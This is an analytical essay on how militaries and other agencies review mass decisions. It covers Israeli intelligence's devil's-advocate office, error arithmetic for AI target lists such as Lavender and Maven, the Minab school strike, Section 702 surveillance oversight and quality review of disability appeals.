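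Aman tried to keep dissent from becoming a ritual by making formal counter-papers rare. Their rarity gave Even's 1998 paper extra weight, and the 2008 rule was supposed to guarantee an answer. Nobody has published a list of the department's warnings about Gaza before September 2023, so it is hard to say how often they were false alarms. The leaders may have ignored a good forecaster, or one that had predicted a confrontation every year.

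Experimental results are more favorable to devil's advocacy than Betts was. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled laboratory studies that compared people who received only an expert's recommendation with people who also received a critique of it. On average, those who saw the critique made better decisions. But the participants had the critique in front of them and a task to finish, so the experiments avoided the problem that caused Kashi's letter to fail.

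In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had some groups face a member who really disagreed with them and others face someone assigned to argue the opposing case. They tested three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The genuine dissenter stimulated more and better original thinking than any of them. In a related experiment, assigned advocates tended to prompt people to think of further arguments for the view they already held. If the same happens among intelligence analysts, a counter-paper could leave them more confident in a bad estimate.

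Aman's "different opinion" memo relies on officers to volunteer sincere disagreement, which an army cannot order, whereas a permanent office at least pays someone to object. Kuperwasser says that nobody used the memo before 7 October. Sarit Shapira, a former head of behavioural sciences at Aman, suggests a reason in a chapter for Maarachot. Under a career system that the army introduced in 2016, officers who do not reach lieutenant colonel by about 35 have to leave, and their promotion depends heavily on their commanders' opinion. She suspects that they think twice before contradicting those commanders. Her evidence is thin, consisting of her own long service and interviews with six retired senior officers, but the incentive to stay quiet is clear.

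Intelligence services have also tried to build the challenge into the analyst's own work through structured techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists rival explanations and looks for evidence against each. David Mandel and colleagues (2018) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Half had recently learned the technique and used it on a probability problem, while the others worked as they liked. The group without the technique was slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging several analysts' answers, reduced the typical error by 61%.

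According to Kuperwasser, Aman used competing hypotheses only sporadically, and its analysts still ruled out a broad ground attack from Gaza.

### Testing instead of arguing

Yoni Hertz, a retired division head in the Shin Bet, wants to replace the artificial opponent. In a 2025 chapter for Maarachot, he argues that analysts who follow an enemy for years build a frame, a settled view of the enemy that filters out whatever does not fit. He considers the Control Department too artificial a mechanism to break that frame. He also says the analysts' interpretive method lets a talented researcher prove a claim and its opposite equally convincingly. A director who receives two such papers has no good way to choose between them and will presumably stay with the one he already believes.

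Hertz's alternative borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that it must be possible to prove a scientific theory false. Each assessment would list everything the enemy might do, with probabilities that add up to 100%, and would make a prediction clear enough to be proved wrong. Analysts would keep trying to refute it, and would have to revise their picture of the enemy whenever events departed from the forecast, even slightly.

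Hertz says that analysts used this approach successfully in the 2000s, when he ran a research staff at the Shin Bet, but he gives no figures. A harder problem is that large surprises are rare. Suppose one team puts the chance of a major attack at 5% a year and another at 20%. Five years without an attack have a 77% chance of happening if the first team is right and a 33% chance if the second is. Such a run would favour the first team only slightly and refute neither. Hertz therefore needs small predictions, such as when Hamas will hold its annual exercise. His rules would have required analysts to explain why the 2023 exercise took place in September instead of December.

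A service can also score well on its own test without being any safer. In her chapter for Maarachot, Treger writes that the Dutch devil's advocate office compared its service's forecasts with what happened and found more than 80% were correct. An analyst who predicted no war every year would be right at least as often, but would be wrong in the year a war began.

The department's defenders think that critics like Hertz are using the wrong measure. In a review for INSS, Kobi Michael quotes the conclusion of Maarachot's history that the department succeeds when it "encourages competition over the interpretation", whether or not its forecasts come true. Analysts who expect to be challenged state their assumptions more clearly and work harder to justify them. This argument has some merit. As the former members remark, if the department were usually right, the army should keep it and abolish the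 Research Division.

But the navy never sent its answer and the Research Division never distributed one on Egypt, so on those occasions there was no competition and the department failed by its defenders' standard too. Its defenders may also be crediting it with an effect that nobody has measured, since no one has compared estimates that analysts wrote with and without the prospect of a challenge. According to the history, the department's effectiveness depends on how much the head of Aman trusts the department's head, so the department has very little authority of its own.

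### Time or attention

Shortage of time does not seem to have been the department's main obstacle. It left a subject unexamined at least once, with the reactor, but in the other failures its officers had found time to object.

| Case | What stopped the objection | Would a smaller caseload have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1998–2000 | Aman's leaders read it, debated it and disagreed | No |
| Coastal missile, 2003–2006 | The navy did not answer, and Kashi did not ask again | Perhaps, if he had used the time to follow up |
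| Syrian reactor, 2006 | The department made the wrong estimate itself | Perhaps, with specialists on the subject |
| Egypt, 2010–2011 | The Research Division ignored the rule that required an answer | No |
| Gaza, September 2023 | Senior readers received it and kept their estimate | Probably not, although more staff might have found better evidence |

These failures had two causes. The navy and the Research Division could ignore the department because it had no power to make them respond. Aman's leaders did respond on Lebanon, but thought the argument was wrong. Authority to demand a reply would have fixed only the first problem. To fix the second, the department would have needed the power to impose a precaution, such as more troops on the Gaza border for a month, while the argument continued. An army is unlikely to give two officers that power without knowing how often they are right.

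Scale did not cause most of the department's failures, which weakens the pessimists' explanation. But the record strengthens their conclusion about target lists, because an army that would not answer a few formal papers a year is unlikely to answer dozens of objections a day.

This is also a problem for proposals to have dissent offices review the system that nominates targets. An army could ignore three or four formal papers a year on that system as easily as the Research Division ignored the paper on Egypt. Advocates of system review can reply that a measured fault is harder to dismiss than a theory about Mubarak's generals. Kashi's letter is a reason not to rely on that. He cited specific reports that anyone in naval intelligence could look up, and the analysts who received the letter already knew about them.

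## Which errors a review of the system can find

Even an army that acted on every paper from its dissent office would attack some people who were not lawful targets. Reviewers of a system that nominates targets can remove wrong names in bulk only if the errors share a cause. How much a review can achieve therefore depends on how the errors arise, which is hard to find out.

### Shared and case-specific errors

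Mislabelled rescue workers in the training data can cause a shared error, and a reviewer who finds the bad labels can get all the affected names removed together. A case-specific error comes from the facts of a single nomination. The New York Times found examples in a hidden Pentagon archive of the American air war in the Middle East. In early 2017, American forces mistook a dark vehicle at an intersection in West Mosul for a car bomb. Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children were inside, fleeing the fighting. The strike killed them and three other civilians. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State position and struck the building, but a military review found that the object was a child.

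No correction to a database would have prevented either mistake. But errors that look specific to one case can share a cause. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. A reviewer looking at one wrong identification might blame a blurred picture, but would see the pattern after sorting all the results by weather, and could then recommend that nobody rely on the software under cloud. These figures are at least two years old and concern recognising objects in images, which is only part of nominating a target.

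The number of wrong names that removing a shared cause would correct depends on the mix of errors. Suppose again that 3,700 of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list were wrong. If one shared cause produced 60% of the errors, removing it would take 2,220 people off the list and leave 1,480 wrong names. If it produced only 6%, removing it would take 222 people off and leave 3,478 wrong names. Both percentages are assumptions, since no army has published a breakdown of its system's errors.

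In the first case, system review solves most of the problem. In the second, the pessimists are nearly right, because a small office cannot catch most of the wrong names. System review is still worth doing, though. Two officers could check 80 names in two weeks, and about eight of those would be wrong, whereas finding the 6% cause in the same time would remove 222 wrong names.

Even in the first case, system review would not save much time on individual checks, because most of the list was already correct. Removing 2,220 names leaves 34,780, which would take 69,560 hours to check at two hours each, compared with 74,000 before. If the checks still caught half the errors, each wrong name removed would take 94 analyst-hours instead of 40. A commander could cite that increase to argue that checking every name was no longer feasible, so a successful system review might weaken the legal argument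 for case review.

This arithmetic also assumes that each wrong name is on the list for only one reason. A rescue worker might be listed both because of his chat groups and because he often changes phones. If developers corrected for one, the other might keep him above the threshold.

An army could estimate the mix of errors from a sample of names it had already checked. If 10% of 300 names were wrong, analysts would have 30 errors to investigate. A cause behind 60% of the errors would appear in about 18 of them, and a cause behind 6% in about two. Thirty cases are too few for a precise percentage but enough to tell these two situations apart. In Gaza, analysts could have started by testing whether Lavender's reported tendency to flag police and rescue workers explained many of the errors.

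### Thresholds and rare targets

Some errors arise because fighters are rare. In a population of one million that includes 30,000 fighters, a system that finds 90% of the fighters would list 27,000 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 970,000 people, it would add 9,700 who are not fighters. About 26% of the 36,700 names on the list would then be wrong, even though the system correctly left out 99% of the non-fighters.

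The table compares this setting with a stricter and a looser one. All the rates are assumptions.

| Setting | Fighters listed | Non-fighters listed | Total names | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: finds 70% of fighters, flags 0.2% of others | 21,000 | 1,940 | 22,940 | 8% |
| Middle: finds 90%, flags 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 26% |
| Loose: finds 95%, flags 2% | 28,500 | 19,400 | 47,900 | 41% |

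Lowering the threshold adds a group with a much higher share of non-fighters than the list as a whole. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 11,200 people, of whom 9,700, or 87%, are not fighters. An army that had attacked everyone on the middle list and then lowered the threshold to find more targets would be choosing from these 11,200 people.

The list can also get worse even if nobody changes the settings. If 10,000 of the fighters died or left, the middle setting would list 18,000 fighters and the same 9,700 other people, so 35% of the names would be wrong. A test from the second week of a war may therefore overstate the system's accuracy in the tenth week.

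These errors do not fit neatly into either type. Each of the 9,700 people may be on the list for a different reason, but a single setting determines how many there are. A reviewer who persuaded the army to move from the middle setting to the strict one would remove 7,760 wrong names without learning anything about those people. The change would also remove 6,000 fighters from the list, so commanders might refuse it.

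The same reasoning gives the accuracy Lavender would have needed in Gaza, which had a population of 2.3 million. For only 3,700 of the system's 37,000 names to be wrong, it could have flagged no more than about 1.6 of every 1,000 residents who didn't belong on the list. If it had flagged 1% of them, almost 23,000 names would have been wrong.

B., whose colleagues lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, was not the only anonymous source to describe looser settings during the war. Elliott adds that Unit 8200 reportedly "tweaked" the search parameters, which are secret, in the first weeks to widen the search, and that the newspapers' four sources attributed the 37,000 names to the new version.

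Unlike lowering a threshold, widening a definition changes whom the model is used to find, so a clerk in the Hamas government could get a high rating. Elliott imagines a search for men of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus, and says it would be criminal to kill someone on that basis alone. A reviewer who monitored only the threshold would not notice that the definition had changed.

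### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. A UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles and 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles. It reports that after the first hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room.

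President Trump at first blamed Iran. But the missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in this war, and a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, reported that an intelligence error was probably the cause. The US military has never formally accepted responsibility. However, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

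The school building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which manages the military's target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. Central Command officers reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

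An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and US government auditors had criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

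The military reportedly used seven-year-old images. If so, their age was not the main problem, because pictures from 2019 would already have shown the fence and the new entrances. Somebody had to notice these changes and conclude that the label was wrong.

The military also had warnings that its records were old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that, according to CNN's sources, alerts in the target-development software repeatedly prompted officers to re-verify old intelligence. Common Dreams, summarising the same CNN report, says senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", but the targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at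 the start of the war. Both articles rely on the same three anonymous people, so they do not confirm each other.

Other safeguards may also have failed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. American commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

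### The disputed role of AI

Semafor's sources blame people for the strike. They say the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. Software might even have prevented the strike, since a simple search could have found the school in Iranian business listings. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who also said in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

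Later reporting describes a larger role for software. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the school was among the sites Maven recommended attacking on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

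These accounts can be reconciled. The label was wrong before any AI system used it. Maven may then have turned it into a recommendation, which officers approved without checking the label. In that case, Palantir could truthfully say its software had worked as designed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

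Software can do harm even when it works as designed. Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the old label, giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who saw a ten-year-old database entry might have doubted it, but the same entry in a new list of recommendations would look current. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show how much the recommendation influenced the decision. The Pentagon's investigation might show this, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by late October 2026.

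### A wrong label and an old database

The mistake about the school concerned one building, but it went uncorrected because of wider failures in the system. Analysts' notes did not reach the target database, and commanders approved targets without refreshing old records. Any building that had changed use since its last proper review was at risk for the same reasons.

Outdated target data was also a well-known problem. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Adil Haque, a Rutgers law professor quoted by Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was more than a decade old. Most of these old records may still have been correct, since a naval base usually stays a naval base. This would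 make the fault easy to overlook until it led to a disaster.

A system reviewer could have found the fault by sorting the target list by when each record was last verified. The alerts in the targeting software did something similar. But a record's age does not show whether the building has changed, so someone has to recheck old records one by one, whereas developers can remove a bad signature from a model and recalculate every rating at once.

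Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 targets for the first day had old records, and that 1% of those 400 buildings had become civilian. At two hours each, checking the 400 would take 800 hours, or one day's work for 100 analysts, and would find four civilian buildings. In this invented example, system review narrows 1,000 files to the 400 that analysts then review case by case. Because buildings don't move, analysts could do most of this checking before the war.

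The Minab strike is good evidence that shared errors occur in target lists and that reviewers can find them with little effort. A single case is poor evidence of what share of all errors they make up. The strike is also weak support for relying on warnings alone because, according to CNN, the commanders had been warned.

### Finding out who died

Reviewers can measure the error rate only if they reliably know what each target really was. Many intelligence estimates can eventually be checked against events. Israel learned, for example, whether attacks would decrease after it left Lebanon, and whether Hezbollah had a missile that could hit a ship.

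An army often learns little about whether a nomination was correct. When it bombs a house in enemy territory, it usually cannot send anyone to identify the dead, and its file already describes the targeted man as a militant. Unless someone investigates independently, the army may count him as a confirmed target, in which case a wrong nomination would improve the system's recorded accuracy.

Routine damage assessments may not reveal the mistake. The CNN reporter Cohen describes the American military's three-stage assessment in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two stages answer basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. On that question alone, the Minab strike would count as a success, because the missiles apparently hit the building that the officers had selected.

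In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all relevant images and other intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen's sources said the military almost always orders this assessment immediately after a noteworthy strike, but had not ordered one for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace the assessment and that the two could not run at the same time. One source disagreed and accused the Pentagon of "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted the president by finding that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the head of the DIA later lost his job.

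Central Command also restricted access to interviews with service members involved in the strike, even though Cohen's sources thought they could help commanders avoid similar mistakes. A dissent office without access to such interviews would lack the best evidence about how the targeting system failed.

The targeting software can make this gap in knowledge worse. Klare says that Maven can process damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. If those reports record only what the missiles destroyed, the software gets rapid feedback on what is left to attack but none on whether the last target was lawful. On 8 April the White House claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran were legitimate, which, taken literally, includes the school.

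The errors that become public are probably not typical. The error at Minab became known because many children died and because satellite images, photographs of missile fragments and a preliminary inquiry all pointed to the same explanation. There is much less public evidence when a man is killed at home after a model wrongly rates him as a militant. Reviewers who studied only known mistakes would probably overestimate the share caused by old building records and underestimate the share caused by bad signatures.

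Outside groups can compare the total harm before and after an army adopts new software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American military AI in Somalia published by Airwars, found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm, which increased when the military introduced it. This counts against the claim that such software protects civilians, but other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. A reviewer also cannot tell from a total which names were wrong, or why.

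Testing the system on people whose status is already known avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to identify the dead. In the imaginary dissent paper, the system rated 54 of 200 police and rescue workers above the threshold, or 27%. If there were 5,000 such workers in the territory and the 200 were a fair sample, about 1,350 would be on the list, which would be 36% of 3,700 wrong names. The dissent office could therefore estimate how much one shared cause contributes to the errors before any strike, but the test would not reveal causes the office had not thought to test.

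### Scoring forecasts and nominations

According to a footnote in Maarachot's history, the Dutch devil's advocate office scored its service's forecasts, found more than 80% correct, and recorded which unit made each forecast, its type and its time horizon. A team's resources made no decisive difference to the quality of its forecasts. The complexity of the question, for example whether it concerned a weapon or geopolitics, mattered more.

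The most useful finding of this system review of estimates was probably that extra staff made little difference, which nobody could have learned from a single forecast. On a target list, a score of 80% could mean that one person in five was not a lawful target.

An equivalent for nominations would need more preparation. Before any strikes, the dissent office would have to draw a random sample of nominations, including names that analysts later rejected, and save each person's rating, the evidence and the threshold in force. Otherwise, the army could improve its own score by changing the definition of a militant afterwards. People outside the targeting unit would then have to establish, without seeing the ratings, who each person was and whether that person was a lawful target at the time. They would need evidence that the model had not used, which might include hospital records, captured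 membership lists or interviews after a ceasefire.

They would also need to record how often they could not tell whether someone was a lawful target. Suppose they investigated 300 people and found that 150 were lawful targets and 30 were not, but could not tell for the other 120. The army would report 90% accuracy if it counted the uncertain cases as correct, 83% if it left them out, and 50% if it counted them as wrong. To be honest about the uncertainty, it would need to report the whole range, from 50% to 90%.

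People whom the army nominated as targets but never attacked would be especially useful, because investigators might be able to interview them or follow what they did later. The results could take months or years, too late for most people on the current list, but they could stop the army from using the same signatures in its next war.

Buildings are much easier to check, because investigators can often establish a building's use while it is still standing. A dissent office could take 500 random records from a target bank in peacetime and check each against recent images, maps and business listings. At two hours a record, ten officers would need about two and a half weeks. If ten of the 500 buildings had become civilian, the office would estimate that 2% of the bank was wrong. A bank of 13,000 buildings would then contain about 260 errors, plausibly between about 140 and 470. The office could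 also compare old records with recent ones, to see whether age predicted errors well enough for analysts to use it in choosing which files to recheck first.

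## Two cases where review moved from cases to systems

Armies and some other institutions make more decisions about individuals than anyone can argue over one at a time. The United States, for example, monitors hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year and decides huge numbers of benefit claims. In both surveillance and benefits, reviewers have moved some of their effort from single decisions to the rules and habits behind them, so their record is a practical test of system review.

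### Yearly approval instead of individual orders

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government must get a court order by showing a judge probable cause to believe that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. It still needs such an order to target anyone inside the United States, or an American abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised some surveillance outside this process. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and then, in 2008, added Section 702 to the Act, which set up a different procedure for foreigners abroad.

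Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism. They also write rules for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting Americans' information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certifications and rules once a year. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then pick the targets themselves. For each phone number or email address, they must record facts indicating that the user is a foreigner, is abroad and is likely to have or communicate intelligence of an approved kind.

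The table compares the two procedures using figures from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| | Individual orders, 2025 | Section 702, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated targets | 606 | 349,823 |
| Court orders | 278 | 3, including one refusal |
| What the judge decides | Whether there is probable cause against this target | Whether the rules are lawful, on paper and in practice |
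| Who makes the final choice of target | The court | The agencies |

The number of Section 702 targets rose by 20% in a year, from 291,824 in 2024 to about 350,000. That is about 960 a day, or 87 for each of the court's 11 judges if they had to approve every target. The daily total is close to the thousand a day that the United States claimed for its targeting systems in Iran, though the comparison is rough because many surveillance targets carry over from one year to the next.

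### The case reviews that remained

Case review continues under Section 702. According to ODNI, the Justice Department examines every NSA targeting decision, but only after the agency has made it. The department and ODNI also assess the agencies' compliance twice a year. Every violation they identify is reported to the court and to Congress, and the agencies may have to delete information or withdraw reports that used it.

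Reading 349,823 decisions once, at ten minutes each, would take about 29 analyst-years. A government can evidently staff case review on this scale when the law requires it, although nobody has published how long each review takes.

The reported error rates are very low. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), gives targeting compliance rates of at least 99.82% at the NSA and 99.96% at the FBI between 2021 and 2024. Applied to last year's targets, the NSA rate would mean at most about 630 violations.

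However, these rates measure whether analysts followed the rules, not whether they were right about the target. An analyst who reasonably expects a man to discuss terrorism has complied even if the man knows nothing about it. An officer told only to check that a target was male could likewise score nearly 100%.

The report is also less independent than the board's name suggests. The board's staff wrote it when the board had only one member left, a Republican, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) treats this as a reason for doubt. The staff had access to classified material, but the compliance rates come from the Justice Department's and ODNI's own assessments.

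### A fault that no target file would show

In 2011 the court learned that the NSA was collecting messages between Americans who had nothing to do with its targets. The agency was taking some messages directly from the internet's main cables, where they often travel in bundles. If one message in a bundle concerned a target, the agency took the whole bundle. Checking the targets could not have revealed this fault, because the analysts had chosen them correctly and the excess came from the collection equipment.

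The government disclosed this to the court in May 2011. The NSA then examined a random sample of about 50,000 bundles by hand, and Judge John Bates estimated from the results that the NSA was acquiring up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. In October he ruled that the agency's rules for handling the bundles violated both the act and the Constitution. The agency wrote stricter rules, which he approved the next month, and later deleted the older material.

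By then the practice had been running for at least three years, and the court had approved the programme without knowing that it included this practice. A judge can review a system properly only if the description of it is accurate, and Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major surveillance programme.

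The remedy also failed. The new rules prohibited analysts from searching this material for named Americans, but in October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had run such searches much more often than it had previously disclosed. The court withheld its yearly approval while the government looked for a solution. In 2017, more than five years after the court's first ruling, that refusal forced the NSA to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, which were the most troublesome part of the collection. Congress banned the practice in 2024.

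### The FBI's searches

The FBI receives material on only about 3% of Section 702 targets, but it can search that material for Americans who communicated with them. Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's practice violated this requirement and the Constitution. In one 2017 episode, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers connected with people who had access to its buildings and systems.

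The problem continued after the ruling. An April 2022 opinion described an analyst who had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the search terms were connected enough to foreign influence to justify a search. These were shared errors, since one mistaken idea of what the rules allowed produced thousands of improper searches at once.

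Effective reforms came between 2021 and 2024, four to seven years after the 2017 searches. Some changed the system, so FBI users now have to select Section 702 data, which searches used to include automatically. Others added case review, so an FBI employee must write down a reason for searching for an American and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval, and two audits follow.

PCLOB reports that the number of such searches fell by 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and that 98.5% of those made between April and November 2024 followed the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general also found that widespread improper searching seemed to have ended, but he relied on oversight reports by the FBI and the Justice Department, so his finding does not independently confirm their figures. *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (Roll Call, 2025) reports that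 he attributes most of the remaining violations to administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

Tighter review can also discourage useful work. PCLOB's staff warn that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment may be stopping FBI employees from running searches that would reveal a threat. An army that punished analysts for every mistaken nomination would probably see a similar effect.

### An opponent in court

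For decades, the surveillance court normally heard only from the government. In 2015 Congress told it to appoint an outside lawyer as *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. The lawyer's role is usually to argue for privacy. Unlike a devil's advocate inside an agency, the lawyer addresses a judge who can refuse the agency's request.

One of the first, Amy Jeffress, argued in 2015 that the FBI should not be free to search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. The judge ruled against her but ordered the FBI to report each time its staff saw an American's information as a result of such a search, so her argument led to records that a later court could use.

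In 2018, outside lawyers argued that the FBI had to track which searches were about Americans and write down why each was justified. Judge Boasberg agreed. The government appealed on the record-keeping question and lost in 2019. Boasberg might have reached the same conclusion without these lawyers, but he adopted a remedy they had proposed.

Since 2024 the court must appoint at least one such lawyer for each yearly approval, and according to PCLOB, the court requires the government to respond to the lawyer's arguments. Aman's Research Division ignored a similar rule over Egypt without consequence, but the American government cannot ignore the outside lawyer so easily because it needs the judge's approval.

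The court sometimes refuses. In February 2025, it rejected a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking because two agencies' rules did not state clearly enough when they could keep and use information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version seven weeks later.

The outside lawyers still depend on the government for the facts, and they cannot appeal when they lose because they are not parties to the case. Their presence since 2015 did not prevent the improper searches described in the 2022 opinion.

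### Congress and the expiry date

Congress gave itself a check by making Section 702 expire unless renewed. The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections helped defeat both a five-year and an 18-month extension. After a brief extension, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day, Congress settled for another short extension, which moved the deadline to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

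A further attempt failed with opposition from both parties, as the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that day, and the law lapsed. But the surveillance continued, because the court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. This seems to have removed the pressure to act. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry.

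*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some Democrats who support the programme want to renew it through the annual defence bill, before a more sceptical Congress arrives in January. Whether the bill would include the renewal was still undecided on 18 November, the latest date covered in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

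The main dispute is over whether the government should need a warrant before searching for Americans' communications. Critics of the programme are therefore asking for a judge to review individual cases, but only for a few thousand searches a year, not all 349,823 targets. An army could similarly reserve its most demanding review for the nominations most likely to be wrong or to kill civilians.

The lapse also suggests that expiry dates can take effect too late. If approval of a nominating system expired but existing permissions lasted another nine months, an army could finish a war before the expiry had any effect.

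### Disability hearings

The second case comes from the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to Americans whose disabilities prevent them from working. Applicants the agency turns down can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If the judge also denies the claim, they can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the council changed its approach. For years it corrected mistakes one at a time, often by sending a case back to the judge. The most common reasons for sending cases back hardly changed, so people evidently learned little from the corrections. Council members knew from experience which mistakes recurred, but without data they could not persuade the agency to change its policies. The agency also checked small random samples of decisions to see whether the outcomes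 were right, but the resulting reports made little difference.

From 2008, the council's staff recorded their findings on standard forms. They worked from a decision tree that mapped the agency's policies onto about 2,000 possible outcomes. The forms contained more than 500 questions, but a reviewer answered only those relevant to the case. The tree helped reviewers check whether a judge had considered each issue the policies required, but it did not prescribe the judge's conclusion.

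The answers showed where errors clustered. Suppose 300 decisions come back from one region, and in 120 of them the judge ignored a doctor's opinion. A reviewer who reads one of these files sees a careless judge, but someone who counts across all 300 sees that the region needs training or that the policy on doctors' opinions is unclear. The agency used the data for training and to give judges feedback.

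In the 2011 financial year the council set up a Division of Quality, which has since examined a random sample of 3,500 to 7,100 unappealed cases each year. At first it concentrated on decisions to award benefits. Successful applicants rarely complain, so a review that relied on appeals would miss nearly all the awards that should have been refused. Reviewing target lists only after complaints would have the same weakness, since people whom an army wrongly kills cannot complain, and their families may never learn why the army chose them.

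The samples were large enough to compare regions. But there were more than a thousand judges, and the samples included only a few decisions per judge, too few to assess any one of them. The division therefore also carried out focused reviews of judges and issues that looked unusual in the data.

Ray and Lubbers report large improvements in productivity and decision quality. Their account of how the method works is convincing, but their evidence that it caused the improvements is weaker. Gerald Ray helped build the system and won a presidential award for his work on it. The agency was also switching from paper to electronic files, which could have improved its decisions without any new form of review.

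An army could collect similar data during ordinary target checks. If analysts rejected 100 of 1,000 nominations a day and chose a cause for each rejection from a fixed list, they would have 700 recorded causes after a week. A fault behind only 6% of the rejections would appear about 42 times. If officers approved names after 20 seconds and recorded nothing, a dissent office would have no such data.

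### A quality programme that failed

A rigorous test comes from another agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over veterans' benefits. The board assigned experienced lawyers to check randomly selected draft decisions and correct serious legal errors before it issued them. The stated aim was to reduce appeals and the number of cases that courts sent back.

Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, used data on more than 500,000 of the board's cases to see whether the checks worked. Because cases were selected for checking at random, any difference in later outcomes between checked and unchecked cases should reflect the effect of the review. The cases that the lawyers had checked "fared no better than cases that were not".

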